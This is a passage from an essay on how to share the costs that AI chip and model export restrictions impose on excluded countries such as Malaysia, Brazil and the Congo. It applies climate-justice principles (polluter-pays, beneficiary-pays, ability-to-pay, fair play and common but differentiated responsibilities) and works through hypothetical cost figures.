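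But excluded countries also fall back on open models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people towards less visible suppliers and can increase the danger. If a Chinese company publishes a model that keeps clinics in Kenya running after an American company withdraws, it reduces the harm caused by the restriction but possibly adds to the risk. A fair assessment would include both effects, which is another reason why simply counting models is a poor basis for deciding who owes what.

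*Buyers* contribute least. A hospital in São Paulo that pays for a model helps to fund the next one, but its payments are a tiny part of the developer's income, and it usually has to trust the developer's safety claims. *Notes to Climate Justice* (Caney 2020) describes people who buy a car because reliable experts have confirmed its low emissions, unaware that the manufacturer has fooled the testing equipment. They can reasonably plead ignorance, and so can a hospital that relied on a misleading safety test, but not a company that deliberately buys a model because of its weak safeguards.

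Charging excluded buyers for their share would be odd. Once a restriction cuts them off, they stop funding the developer, so they would be paying for a contribution that the restriction had ended.

### Three meanings of "did not create the risk"

When a government protests that its country did not create the risk, it may mean any of three things:

- *Origin*: the country did not start the development that made AI dangerous.
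- *Present contribution*: nothing the country does now makes the danger greater.
- *Future contribution*: the country would not make the danger greater if it had the chips or models.

Most excluded countries can truthfully make the first two claims. Restricting states mainly dispute the claim about the future. They argue that if supply continued, buyers might divert the chips or the country might use them to build its own frontier developer. Past diversion is evidence for such a forecast, and it makes the smugglers guilty, but it doesn't make the whole country a creator of the risk.

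The risk that a country would add in future can justify a precaution, but it is a weak reason to make that country pay the full cost. The polluter-pays principle requires a new factory to buy its own filters. By analogy, a country that wants advanced chips should pay for reasonable measures against smuggling, and a new developer should pay for its own safety tests. But it doesn't follow that either should bear the cost of a ban that applies no matter how careful they are.

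*Malaysia* has no frontier developer, so its claims about origin and present contribution are strong. Its claim about the future is weaker. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by all routes by the end of 2025, which is about a third of China's AI compute but only about 4 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which was generally legal at the time.

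Malaysia's government should therefore pay for proper records and inspections, which it admits it has lacked. Suppose that tracking every advanced chip would cost Country M $50 million a year and would let the restricting state adopt a milder rule, cutting M's losses from $1 billion to $400 million. If M refuses to track the chips, it can't reasonably ask others to cover the $600 million it could have avoided. If M does track them, it has done its part, and it isn't obvious that it alone should bear the remaining $400 million or the cost of tracking chips on another state's behalf.

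Malaysia's tracking differs from a factory's filters, which stop the factory's own smoke, because much of the tracking would serve an American policy towards China. Ordinary customs records are Malaysia's responsibility. Special checks that only the American rule makes necessary are closer to a service to the United States, and there is a good case for sharing their cost.

Brazil shows that a country's record on carbon is a poor guide to its record on AI. Carbon Brief's *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?* ranks it among the largest emitters since 1850, with about 5 per cent of the total when deforestation is included. But it doesn't appear among the main sources of notable AI models. Stanford HAI shows a relatively high number of data centres there, but a data centre may do only low-risk work, such as running a bank's website. The trade figures that count against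 Malaysia aren't evidence about Brazil, so a licence requirement for Brazil needs separate evidence.

Brazil could also become a new frontier developer. A Brazilian company as careful as OpenAI would add about as much danger as one more OpenAI. The United States might answer that the world can't safely have another such company, however careful, but if so, that is only because the existing companies got there first. Late industrialisers face the same problem with carbon. Evans calculates that past emissions have used up more than 95 per cent of what the world could emit while keeping warming to 1.5°C. If earlier contributors have left no room for a newcomer, the polluter-pays principle gives the newcomer a claim to payment from them, but no right to build a dangerous model.

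The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, has the strongest case. It is a large source of carbon from deforestation, and together with Brazil and Indonesia it produced 57 per cent of the world's net land-use emissions from 2015 to 2024, according to Friedlingstein et al. But it played no part in creating frontier AI and does not add to the danger now. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions, the large data-centre sites that rent out computing, in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs. The study calls countries without a cloud region the "Compute Desert". A few dozen chips for a hospital in Kinshasa could still be stolen, but they would make no noticeable difference to anyone's ability to train a frontier model.

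Although the country did not create the risk, it would be owed little compensation for a restriction on chips alone, because it could have bought so few. It has more to lose from an order like the one in June 2026. Under the polluter pays principle, the developer that built the withdrawn model and the government that allowed it to be built would pay for that loss.

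## Whether those who benefit or those who can afford it should pay

Dividing the cost of a restriction by responsibility requires measuring how much each country and company added to the danger, and every available measure is poor. Two other principles don't require this measurement. Under the *beneficiary-pays principle*, those who gain from a harmful or protective practice should bear its costs, whether or not they caused the problem. Under the *ability-to-pay principle*, those who can bear a cost with the least sacrifice should bear more of it.

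Philosophers have mostly applied both principles to climate change, where the closest parallel to a chip restriction is the protection of rainforests. Yasuní National Park in Ecuador sits on nearly 900 million barrels of oil. In 2010, Ecuador offered to leave an oil field there undeveloped if foreigners contributed $3.6 billion by 2023. It ended the scheme in 2013, with $13 million in the fund. Armstrong (2015) argues in *Fairness, Free-Riding and Rainforest Protection* that outsiders should share the cost of keeping such forests, including the income a country gives up, because the trees absorb everyone's carbon. A country that goes without chips for the sake of the world's safety also loses income, but unlike Ecuador, it has no choice.

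### Safety and market advantage

Chip restrictions can produce both safety and market advantage. If they prevent an engineered pandemic, people everywhere are safer, and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. Market advantage goes mainly to the restricting state's firms, and some of it comes at the excluded country's expense. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur stops waiting for a Malaysian cloud company to get a chip licence and rents from an exempt American competitor in Johor, the American company gains the business the Malaysian one loses. The switch makes the world safer only if the American company is better at keeping barred customers out.

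The American company might reply that it never asked for the rule. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt discusses that defence using a case by Robert Fullinwider. A man pays builders to repair his driveway, but an enemy switches the instructions and they resurface his neighbour's instead. Fullinwider thinks the neighbour owes nothing, because he didn't choose the benefit. Butt supposes the work cost £500 and the neighbour would have paid £200 for it. The neighbour could then pay £200, but not the full £500, without ending up worse off than if nothing had happened. Butt concludes that innocent beneficiaries can owe something, up to the amount they have gained, if the wrongdoer doesn't pay.

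A cloud company has a weaker objection to paying than the neighbour does, because its gain is money, which it can hand over. In the Country M example, the restricting state's firms make $500 million of extra sales a year. If a fifth of that is profit, they could give up $100 million a year and be no worse off than before the restriction. The fact that they didn't ask for the rule is a reason not to blame them, but it doesn't entitle them to the profit.

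Butt's argument applies only to gains from injustice, and a restriction that lowers a real risk may be justified. But exempting the state's own firms can still be unfair, and the profit from that exemption fits his principle well. Some critics deny that an innocent beneficiary owes a victim anything merely because the same injustice caused both the gain and the loss. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström, 2017) defends the principle against this objection. The objection is weak in the Johor case anyway, because the American company has the business that the Malaysian one would have had.

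An excluded country could try to collect some of this gain itself. A 10 per cent version of the tax on AI output that Irwin and colleagues propose would raise $50 million for Country M if all $500 million of extra sales were to final customers in the country. In practice it would raise less, because the proposal exempts sales to other businesses. The firms might also raise their prices, and M's own people would then pay for part of their compensation.

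Page (2015), in *Qui bono?*, would base payment on the wealth that came from the dangerous activity as well as the gains from a protective policy. He points out that a country can be rich from burning coal and, because of its geography, have little to fear from climate change. Such a country would pay very little if countries paid only for the protection they received. For AI, Page's version of the principle would require payment from shareholders who profited from frontier models and governments that taxed those profits, even if they had no part in building the models.

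### Would excluded countries be free-riding?

If the restricting state paid Country M the full $1 billion that the restriction costs it, M would lose nothing and would gain $200 million worth of added safety, while taxpayers in the restricting state would pay for everybody's protection. That looks like free-riding, and it is the best reason for M to bear part of the cost.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the underlying idea, the *principle of fair play*, in 1955. He held that people who restrict their liberty in a joint enterprise have a right to "a similar submission" from those who benefit (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*). John Rawls adopted a version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that applies only if the arrangement is just and people have accepted its benefits voluntarily.

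The principle can also apply between states. Armstrong imagines two countries that fish in the same lake. Methane starts to leak on one country's side and will kill all the fish unless that country pays for a concrete cap. The other country may guess that its neighbour will cap the leak anyway, but it would be unfair to let the neighbour pay the full cost.

Robert Nozick denied that receiving a benefit is enough to create a debt. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a neighbourhood of 365 people that sets up a public address system. Each person spends a day broadcasting records, news and stories. After 138 days, it is the turn of a resident who has sometimes enjoyed listening but never agreed to take part. Nozick argues that this resident does not have to give up his day. If benefiting were enough to create a debt, people could throw books into a stranger's house and demand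 payment for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, people in Nozick's minimal state may likewise decline to pay for protection and still hope to benefit from the general suppression of crime.

George Klosko, an American political philosopher, answers that some goods are so important that people can owe a share of the cost without having accepted them. Defence against invasion is such a good, unlike a neighbour's records, because hardly anyone can live a tolerable life without it. Protection from an engineered pandemic is more like defence. If Klosko is right, a government can't refuse to contribute merely because it never asked to be protected.

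Still, a country that needs protection doesn't need every measure that adds to it. It needs an army, for example, but not necessarily one more submarine. M might reasonably think that spending $200 million on vaccines and disease monitoring would protect it more than the chip restriction does.

Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, also sets conditions that chip restrictions have trouble meeting. What people receive must be worth at least as much as what they have to give. M gives up $1 billion for $200 million worth of safety, so fair play can't justify leaving the whole cost with M. Those who provide the benefit also shouldn't decide alone what the recipients owe for it. In one of Klosko's examples, Clara's neighbours trim the local trees and then tell her to paint the firehouse red. Even if the trees are worth the effort to her, the demand is unfair because she had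 no say. Klosko would settle such disputes within a country by democratic procedures, but Malaysians can't vote in American elections.

The restricting state may not have earned a claim under Hart's principle either, which gives one only to people who have restricted themselves. A state that stops exports but lets its own developers buy as many chips as they like has mostly restricted others. In a reply to Armstrong, Schuppert argues that a country's duty to protect its forests depends partly on whether other countries are doing their part, and a country's duty to accept limits on chips seems to depend partly on this too.

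The restricting state can also be accused of free-riding, because M provides some of the protection by going without chips. In another of Armstrong's examples, ten people depend on plants that a meteor storm will destroy the next day unless the plants are sheltered. Nine of them notice that the tenth is asleep and go back to bed, knowing that he will have to build all the shelters when he wakes up. He does so, furious and with no wish to help them. Armstrong still counts the nine as free-riders. A restricting state that pays nothing is in the same position as the nine, and it can't claim that the benefit was forced on it, because it wrote the rule to get that benefit.

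Even if M has a duty to go without dangerous technology, it may still deserve payment, because someone can have a duty to do a job without having a duty to bear its cost. Armstrong describes a village that assigns its ten strongest people to draw water against wildfires. One spends $10 on travel and another loses $10 in income. Both have a duty to serve, but it would be unfair if the rest of the village didn't help cover their losses.

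### Dividing Country M's $1 billion

Fair play therefore leaves room for a modest contribution from M. One way to set the amount is to charge each country in proportion to the safety it gains:

M's share = cost × M's safety gain ÷ total safety gain.

In millions of dollars a year, Country M's share of the cost is 1,000 × 200 ÷ 5,200, or about 38. The restricting state pays M the other $962 million. M is then $162 million a year better off than before the restriction, and the restricting state is about $4 billion better off, not counting its firms' extra sales. Each pays about 19 cents per dollar of safety benefit it receives.

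The result depends on what counts as a benefit and on who else pays. The table below assumes that M has 50 million people and the restricting state has 350 million.

| Assumption | M's share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $38 million |
| M gives up waiting for proof and accepts a safety gain of only $50 million | $10 million |
| M gains no safety | $0 |
| Every person's safety has the same value as in the restricting state | $125 million |
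| Other countries also gain $4.8 billion of safety and pay their share | $20 million |
| The restricting state's firms first give up $100 million of profit | $35 million |

If both governments halve their estimates of the danger, M's share stays at $38 million, because it depends only on the ratio of their gains. If M alone thinks the danger is a quarter as great, its share falls to $10 million. M therefore has a reason to understate the danger. The restricting state does too, because M's share would rise to $74 million if that state valued its own safety at $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

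If M honestly doubts that it benefits, its objection is harder to answer. The philosopher John Simmons holds that people owe something for a shared benefit only if they accept it knowingly and willingly. Armstrong replies that someone can owe a share without realising it, just as an innocent mistake can leave another person with a bill. But his argument concerns goods that people use up, such as a forest's capacity to absorb carbon. Protecting M leaves no less protection for others, so its refusal to pay doesn't make protection more expensive. An independent estimate of the risk would be fairer than either government's own figure, but M would still need a say in who made it.

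Under the beneficiary-pays principle, valuing everyone's safety equally can increase what poor people are charged. In the original figures, the added safety is worth $4 a year to each person in M and about $14 to each person in the restricting state, mainly because people in M have less money. Using $14 for everyone treats their lives as equally valuable, but it also more than triples M's bill.

M might already have paid its share in another way. In the earlier example, M could spend $50 million a year tracking its chips, which would cut its other losses to $400 million. The total cost would then be $450 million, and M's share by benefit would be about $17 million. If all the tracking served the restriction, M would have contributed nearly three times its share through that spending alone.

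### Ability to pay

Caney uses ability to pay to supplement the polluter-pays principle, for costs that nobody can fairly charge to a living polluter. He would have rich people pay more if their wealth came about unjustly. In *The Moral Challenge of Dangerous Climate Change* (2014), Darrel Moellendorf instead makes ability to pay the main basis for sharing the burden, so that climate policy doesn't keep poor countries poor.

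The ability-to-pay principle assigns a cost to those who would suffer least by bearing it, regardless of who caused the danger. This makes it much easier to apply to AI than a principle based on responsibility, because governments publish national income every year, but nobody can say how much a given model added to the risk of a pandemic.

Income alone is a rough measure of sacrifice, however, because $100 means a few restaurant meals to a well-paid engineer and perhaps a month's food to a farm worker. If people in M earn $8,000 a year on average and the restricting state's total income is $30 trillion, M has about 1.3 per cent of the two countries' combined income and would pay $13 million. If the calculation ignores the first $10,000 of each country's average income, M pays nothing.

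The ability-to-pay principle can also require rich states that build no frontier AI to pay. Switzerland has no frontier developer, and the 2025 Diffusion Rule left it off the list of close allies. It could have lost access to chips and still had to help compensate poorer countries. The Swiss might accept this as part of a general duty to help the poor, but they would reasonably ask why the companies that created the danger, or profited from the restriction, weren't paying first.

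Butt's example of an island supports this complaint. A farmer works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos of food a year, while her three neighbours work five hours a day and grow the 200 kilos each of them needs. One neighbour secretly diverts the underground river to water her own land. She gets it wrong, ruins her own harvest and another neighbour's, and kills herself. The third neighbour, who knew nothing about it, harvests 400 kilos instead of 200. Somebody has to feed the neighbour whose crop failed. The hard-working farmer can best afford it, but Butt thinks the neighbour with the unexpected 200 kilos has a special reason to pay, which a rule based only on ability to pay would ignore.

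Separating payment from conduct also weakens a state's incentive to write a careful rule. Suppose rich countries share the cost according to income, and the restricting state pays a quarter. Its officials consider a stricter version that adds no safety, costs excluded countries another $100 million and brings its own firms $30 million in profit. The state would pay $25 million, so the state and its firms together would gain $5 million. If the state had to pay the whole $100 million, they would lose $70 million, and the officials would have a good reason to reject the stricter version.

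### Singapore and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Singapore is one of the richest countries per person, so under the ability-to-pay principle it could bear its own losses from the chip licences and perhaps help cover those of poorer countries. Armstrong (2022), in *Global justice and the opportunity costs of conservation*, describes two standards for deciding when a conservation project has covered the costs of the opportunities people give up. Under the first, the project must not leave people in poverty. Under the second, which he prefers, it must not leave them with worse than average opportunities. If these standards were applied to the chip licences, Singapore would be owed nothing under either.

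That seems right for the ordinary cost of a fair restriction, but not for business that a Singaporean company loses because its American competitor is exempt. A thief isn't entitled to keep a rich man's watch just because the man can afford another. The beneficiary-pays principle explains why the American company should give up its profit from the exemption, however rich Singapore is, and why Singapore should pay for some of the safety it receives.

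For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the beneficiary-pays principle gives a less attractive answer than ability to pay. A country with few hospitals may have more to gain than most from preventing a pandemic, and Armstrong warned in a 2015 article that a broad version of the principle could make the most vulnerable pay. Measuring the benefit by what people can afford to pay would keep the bill small, but even a small bill would take money from clinics. Under ability to pay, the country would owe nothing, and either of Armstrong's standards would support paying people if losing a hosted model left them in poverty.

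However, the Congolese government can't use ability to pay to decide which rich country to ask. The United States could say that Germany should pay, and Germany could say that Japan should. The beneficiary-pays principle is more useful because the government can ask the restricting state, which chose the rule and wanted the safety it brings. That state could pay first and then seek contributions from other rich countries that the rule makes safer. Firms should give up what they gained from unfair exemptions before anyone divides the remaining cost, and countries as poor as the Congo should pay none of it.

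## Common but differentiated responsibilities, from climate to AI

Diplomats have already combined two of these grounds for payment in a principle called *common but differentiated responsibilities* (CBDR). Under it, all states share a duty to act on a common problem, but how much each owes depends on how much it contributed to the problem and how much it can pay. Governments have argued over the principle in climate talks for more than thirty years, so there is a long record of what it can and can't settle, but no treaty applies it to AI.

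### The texts, from 1992 to 2025

The principle got its name from Principle 7 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN summit in 1992. Principle 7 gives states different responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledged a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they had. The United States accepted the wording but stated for the record that it did not interpret Principle 7 as creating any obligation or liability for itself, or as reducing developing countries' responsibilities.

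The UN climate convention dates from the same year and, unlike the declaration, is a treaty. In its preamble, the United Nations (1992) noted that most past and current emissions came from developed countries. Article 3.1 added the words "respective capabilities" to the principle and called on developed countries to take the lead. Under Article 4.7, how far poorer states carry out their commitments depends on whether richer states deliver the money and technology they promised, and ending poverty remains the poorer states' first priority.

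The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used fixed lists of countries to assign obligations. Industrialised countries had to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012, while developing countries had no limits. Because the division dated from 1992, it did not reflect how fast some countries were growing, and Singapore, South Korea and Qatar never had a Kyoto target. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

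Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country submits its own climate plan, though developed countries must still provide finance. Negotiators also added the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. This allowed a country's duties to grow with its economy without new negotiations over a list of countries.

The newest authority on common but differentiated responsibilities is *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a unanimous advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, issued in July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), members of the Paris Agreement must, under the opinion, act with due diligence in accordance with the principle. Due diligence means the effort that can reasonably be expected of a state given its resources,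 so more is expected of Germany than of Malawi. Bansard, who leads a team of reporters at the climate negotiations, thinks the opinion may help put the principle into practice.

The court also held that a state's status as developed or developing can change. The Chinese judge, Xue Hanqin, disagreed because she thought placing states on a spectrum distorts the structure of the climate treaties. The opinion isn't binding and concerns climate law, so it offers only an analogy for AI. The United States, the state most likely to impose AI restrictions on others, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and announced the same month that it would leave the climate convention too.

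### A common duty, unequal burdens and support

CBDR has three parts, and a government can accept one while rejecting another. The *common duty* means no state may ignore the problem. *Unequal burdens* means some states must do more or pay more. *Support* means richer states help poorer ones do their part, with money, technology or expertise.

For AI, the common duty would include keeping dangerous models and large amounts of compute away from people who would misuse them. Country M does its part by keeping proper customs records. Unequal burdens could mean that some countries are allowed to own more chips than others, or that all countries face the same limit but pay different amounts toward it. Support for M could pay for its extra inspections or for the computing its hospitals lose.

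American chip controls differentiate between countries, but in the opposite direction from the climate convention. The 2025 Diffusion Rule favoured eighteen mostly rich allies over the countries it capped, and American developers faced no cap at home. Under a rule modelled on Article 3.1 of the convention, the countries that had built the most dangerous systems would have restrained themselves first.

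### When one country's climate policy costs another

Climate treaties also deal with the costs that one country's protective measures impose on others, which is the closest parallel to a chip restriction. For example, European policies that cut oil use also reduce Nigeria's oil sales. Negotiators call such policies *response measures*. The preamble to the Paris Agreement recognises that countries can be affected by these measures as well as by climate change.

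Under Article 4.8 of the convention, governments must give "full consideration" to the funding, insurance, technology and other help that developing countries need because of response measures. The article lists the countries most likely to need help, among them those that depend heavily on fossil fuels, but it doesn't require governments to pay for it. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters spent years seeking compensation for lost sales. Other governments resisted, partly because Saudi Arabia was rich and partly because its money came from the product causing the damage. A climate fund that governments agreed on in 2001 was supposed to help oil-dependent economies diversify, among other things, but that part never came into operation.

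The oil exporters also had trouble showing that they had lost anything. Economic models predicted that the Kyoto Protocol would cost them billions of dollars a year. Jon Barnett, Suraje Dessai and Michael Webber questioned these forecasts in *Will OPEC Lose from the Kyoto Protocol?* (2004). Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $140 in July 2008. The exporters may still have earned less than they would have without the protocol, but few governments wanted to compensate countries in the middle of a boom. Governments could be just as reluctant to compensate an excluded country whose data-centre industry keeps growing under a chip restriction, even if the industry would otherwise have grown faster.

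Country M has a better claim than Saudi Arabia did. M isn't rich, and most of the income it loses would have come from ordinary computing, such as running a bank's website or reading scans. But M would face the same problem that weakened Article 4.8, which is that nobody agreed in advance on who would pay, how much or for which losses.

Under Article 3.5 of the convention, which Sutton (2025) quotes in full in *Trade-Related Climate Measures*, climate measures, "including unilateral ones", should also not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or disguise restrictions on trade. If a similar rule applied to AI, the US government would have to justify the American exemption in the November 2026 rule, which lets an American company in Johor import chips without a licence when an equally careful Malaysian company nearby can't. But a restriction that treated everyone alike would pass this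 test however much it cost them.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The main dispute over unilateral measures concerns the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods. European factories need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If foreign competitors pay nothing for their emissions, production may move abroad and the emissions with it, which economists call *carbon leakage*. The border charge is meant to make importers pay what a European producer would:

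charge = emissions from making the goods × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad).

Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne, and the exporter has already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home. The charge is 2 × €70, or €140. Importers will pay less until 2034, because European factories still receive some free permits and the EU reduces the charge to account for them.

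IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reports that the charge entered its definitive phase around the start of 2026. Before then, importers only had to report emissions, and they don't buy their first certificates until February 2027. Most evidence of losses therefore still comes from forecasts, as it does for the Diffusion Rule. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated in 2021 that a charge of $44 per tonne would lower incomes in developing countries by $5.9 billion a year while raising them in developed countries. The African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics calculated in 2023 that Africa could lose 0.91 per cent of its output, or about $25 billion a year, but they assumed the charge would cover all imports, which it doesn't.

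Losses caused by the charge will be hard to separate from losses with other causes. Mozambique featured in many of the warnings because it exported so much aluminium to Europe. In December 2025 the owner of its only smelter announced that it would stop production the following March because it couldn't get enough affordable electricity. Comparing Mozambique's exports before and after the charge would wrongly attribute the effects of a power shortage to the charge. Researchers measuring what chip licences cost Indonesia or Brazil will face the same problem.

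The EU has eased the burden, though little of this relief is aimed at poor countries in particular. In 2025 it exempted importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year. According to the European Commission, this frees about 90 per cent of importers from the paperwork while the charge still covers 99 per cent of the emissions. The American chip rules had a comparable exception for small orders, which probably ended in November 2026. The EU exempts no country for being poor, though it does exempt Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland because they belong to its carbon market or have linked theirs to it.

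An exporting country can also keep the money by charging its own factories for carbon. If the steel producer's government raised its carbon price to €80, it would collect €160 per tonne of steel and the EU would collect nothing. This isn't possible with a chip restriction, because refusing a licence raises no revenue for either side to claim or return.

The like-minded developing countries, a negotiating group that includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, argue that the EU's charge reverses the flow of finance that the climate treaties promised. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that supports developing countries' positions, reports that Saudi Arabia made this argument for the group at COP30, the 2025 climate conference. The EU rejected the label "unilateral" and defended the charge as a remedy for carbon leakage. Third World Network also reports that the group extended the complaint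 to import rules on deforestation and standards for carbon intensity at a trade dialogue in 2026.

### What COP30 and COP31 did about it

Brazil, India, China and South Africa tried and failed to get unilateral trade measures onto the agenda at COP28 in 2023, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trade's Emergence at International Climate Talks and the Limits on Consensus*. A year later, governments again kept the issue off the agenda and passed it to a committee of experts on response measures. In June 2025, they settled another agenda dispute by agreeing to discuss the measures in talks on the shift to clean energy, as Down To Earth's *At Bonn climate talks unilateral measures emerge as key flashpoint* describes. Many governments held that trade belonged at the World Trade Organization, not in climate talks, according to C2ES's *Climate and Trade Dialogue* (2026).

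The critics had a modest success at COP30 in Belém. The final decision repeated the wording of Article 3.5 and set up annual dialogues on trade from 2026 to 2028, as the Climate Group's *Moving beyond arguing about CBAM* explains. No decision of this kind had mentioned trade before. The Center on Global Energy Policy attributes the outcome to Brazilian and Chinese diplomacy and the absence of the United States, and warns that new forums in the climate talks have tended to leave disputes unresolved. Brazil also started a separate forum on climate and trade, which isn't meant to produce binding results.

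COP31, in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. Governments also failed to reach consensus on the forum on response measures, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The article, written for Third World Network, blames the pact's collapse on the EU, which insisted on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead describes a small group that blocked such language and a majority that refused a text without it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact along with the EU and the UK, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

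The border charge didn't cause the collapse. But three years after critics first tried to get it on the agenda, the EU had put it into effect and the critics had obtained only a series of conversations. Excluded countries should expect a similar result if they settle for the restricting state's promise to discuss their losses.

In some ways they have a stronger case than the steel exporters. The exporters emit carbon, so the EU can defend its charge as making polluters pay, whereas Malaysia has built no frontier model. A steel producer can also reduce the charge by cutting its emissions, but a Malaysian company will still need a licence however much it improves its security.

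### A formula for responsibility and capacity

A fund or a treaty needs a way to turn the principle into amounts of money. One of the best-known attempts is *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008) by Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict. It gives each country a share of the global cost of climate policy:

country's share = *w* × its share of responsibility + (1 − *w*) × its share of capacity.

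The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much responsibility counts. Capacity is the total income that a country's people earn above $7,500 each per year, adjusted for local prices. Responsibility is their emissions since 1990, excluding those from spending below the same threshold. The calculation accounts for how income is distributed within a country, so a rich person in Delhi adds to India's share, while a poor person in Detroit adds nothing to America's.

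The shares change as countries grow. The framework assigned the United States about 33 per cent of the global cost in 2010 and China 5.5 per cent. For 2030, it projected 25 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Under Kyoto's lists, China's share would have been zero in both years.

Country M's restriction costs it $1 billion a year. Suppose the restricting state has 70 per cent of the responsibility for dangerous AI and 50 per cent of the capacity to pay. A second AI power has 20 per cent of each, and other rich states have 10 per cent of the responsibility and 30 per cent of the capacity. M has none of either. All of these shares are invented. With equal weights, the restricting state's share is

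0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%,

which comes to $600 million a year. The second AI power and the other rich states pay $200 million each. The table shows what happens with other weights, in millions of dollars a year.

| Weight on responsibility | Restricting state | Second AI power | Other rich states | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 75% | 650 | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| 50% | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
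| 25% | 550 | 200 | 250 | 0 |
| 0% | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

Moving the weight from one extreme to the other changes the restricting state's bill by only $200 million, and the second AI power pays the same at any weight because its two shares are equal. The second power would instead argue about how to measure responsibility. With equal weights, it saves $50 million a year for every ten percentage points of responsibility it shifts to the restricting state. China has about 10 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 but produced 30 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so the choice between those two measures would be worth about $108 million a year.

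Giving M no capacity is a small simplification. If half of its 50 million people earned $2,000 a year and the other half $14,000, the richer half would have $162.5 billion in income above the threshold. M would then pay about $1.5 million a year if the restricting state had an economy of $30 trillion and half the world's capacity. Under the index, M pays nothing for the safety it gains, so it also keeps its $200 million of added safety. Charging by benefit, as in the previous section, would take $38 million of that.

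The index is harder to defend for the second AI power. Baer and his colleagues wanted to share the cost of a joint effort by all countries, but a chip restriction may be aimed at the country that owes a fifth of the damage under the index. China is unlikely to pay Malaysia for an American rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computers there. If it refuses and the others divide the cost in the same proportions, the restricting state pays $750 million and the other rich states pay $250 million. Here too, the restricting state could pay the whole sum first and then pursue the others for their shares.

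### Who has invoked the principle for AI

The clearest proposal comes from *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, which all have an interest in the outcome. The report uses the climate principle as a model for sharing responsibility according to development, technological capacity and governance experience. Leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them.

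The same report says that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have little influence on the rules. It criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking and calls for shared technology, special development funds and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. These measures would help poorer countries in general, but not necessarily the countries that a restriction has hurt most, because a country can be poor without having lost access to any chips.

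UN bodies have mostly asked for support without naming the principle. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* proposes an AI centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help and advice. It also suggests a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The report finds that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. The resolution also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which China could cite against chip controls.

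*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as an example of how international law can tie a state's duties to its capabilities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that would overhaul the principle to address AI's carbon emissions, which is a question about electricity, not about who pays for safety restrictions.

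As of early December 2026, no government appears to have called for using CBDR to decide who should compensate countries for chip or model restrictions. The existing proposals are for powerful developers to control the risk and for rich countries to share technology. A government that wanted payment for a particular restriction would need to add what Article 4.8 left out, a duty to cover the losses that response measures cause.

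### Is China a developing country?

China is one of the two leading AI powers and describes itself as a developing country. Under the climate convention's lists, it has no duty to finance others. If an AI treaty copied those lists, China would owe Country M nothing for the dangers that Chinese frontier models create, and it could ask for support itself. Few American politicians would agree to that. The United States rejected Kyoto over a similar complaint when China's emissions were still well below its own.

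China has some grounds for its position, since its average income is far below that of the United States and hundreds of millions of its people are still fairly poor. But average income is a weak guide to who can control a frontier model. Alibaba can afford safety tests even though many people in China are poor. The World Internet Conference's own criterion of technological capacity would put Chinese developers among those with the heaviest duties.

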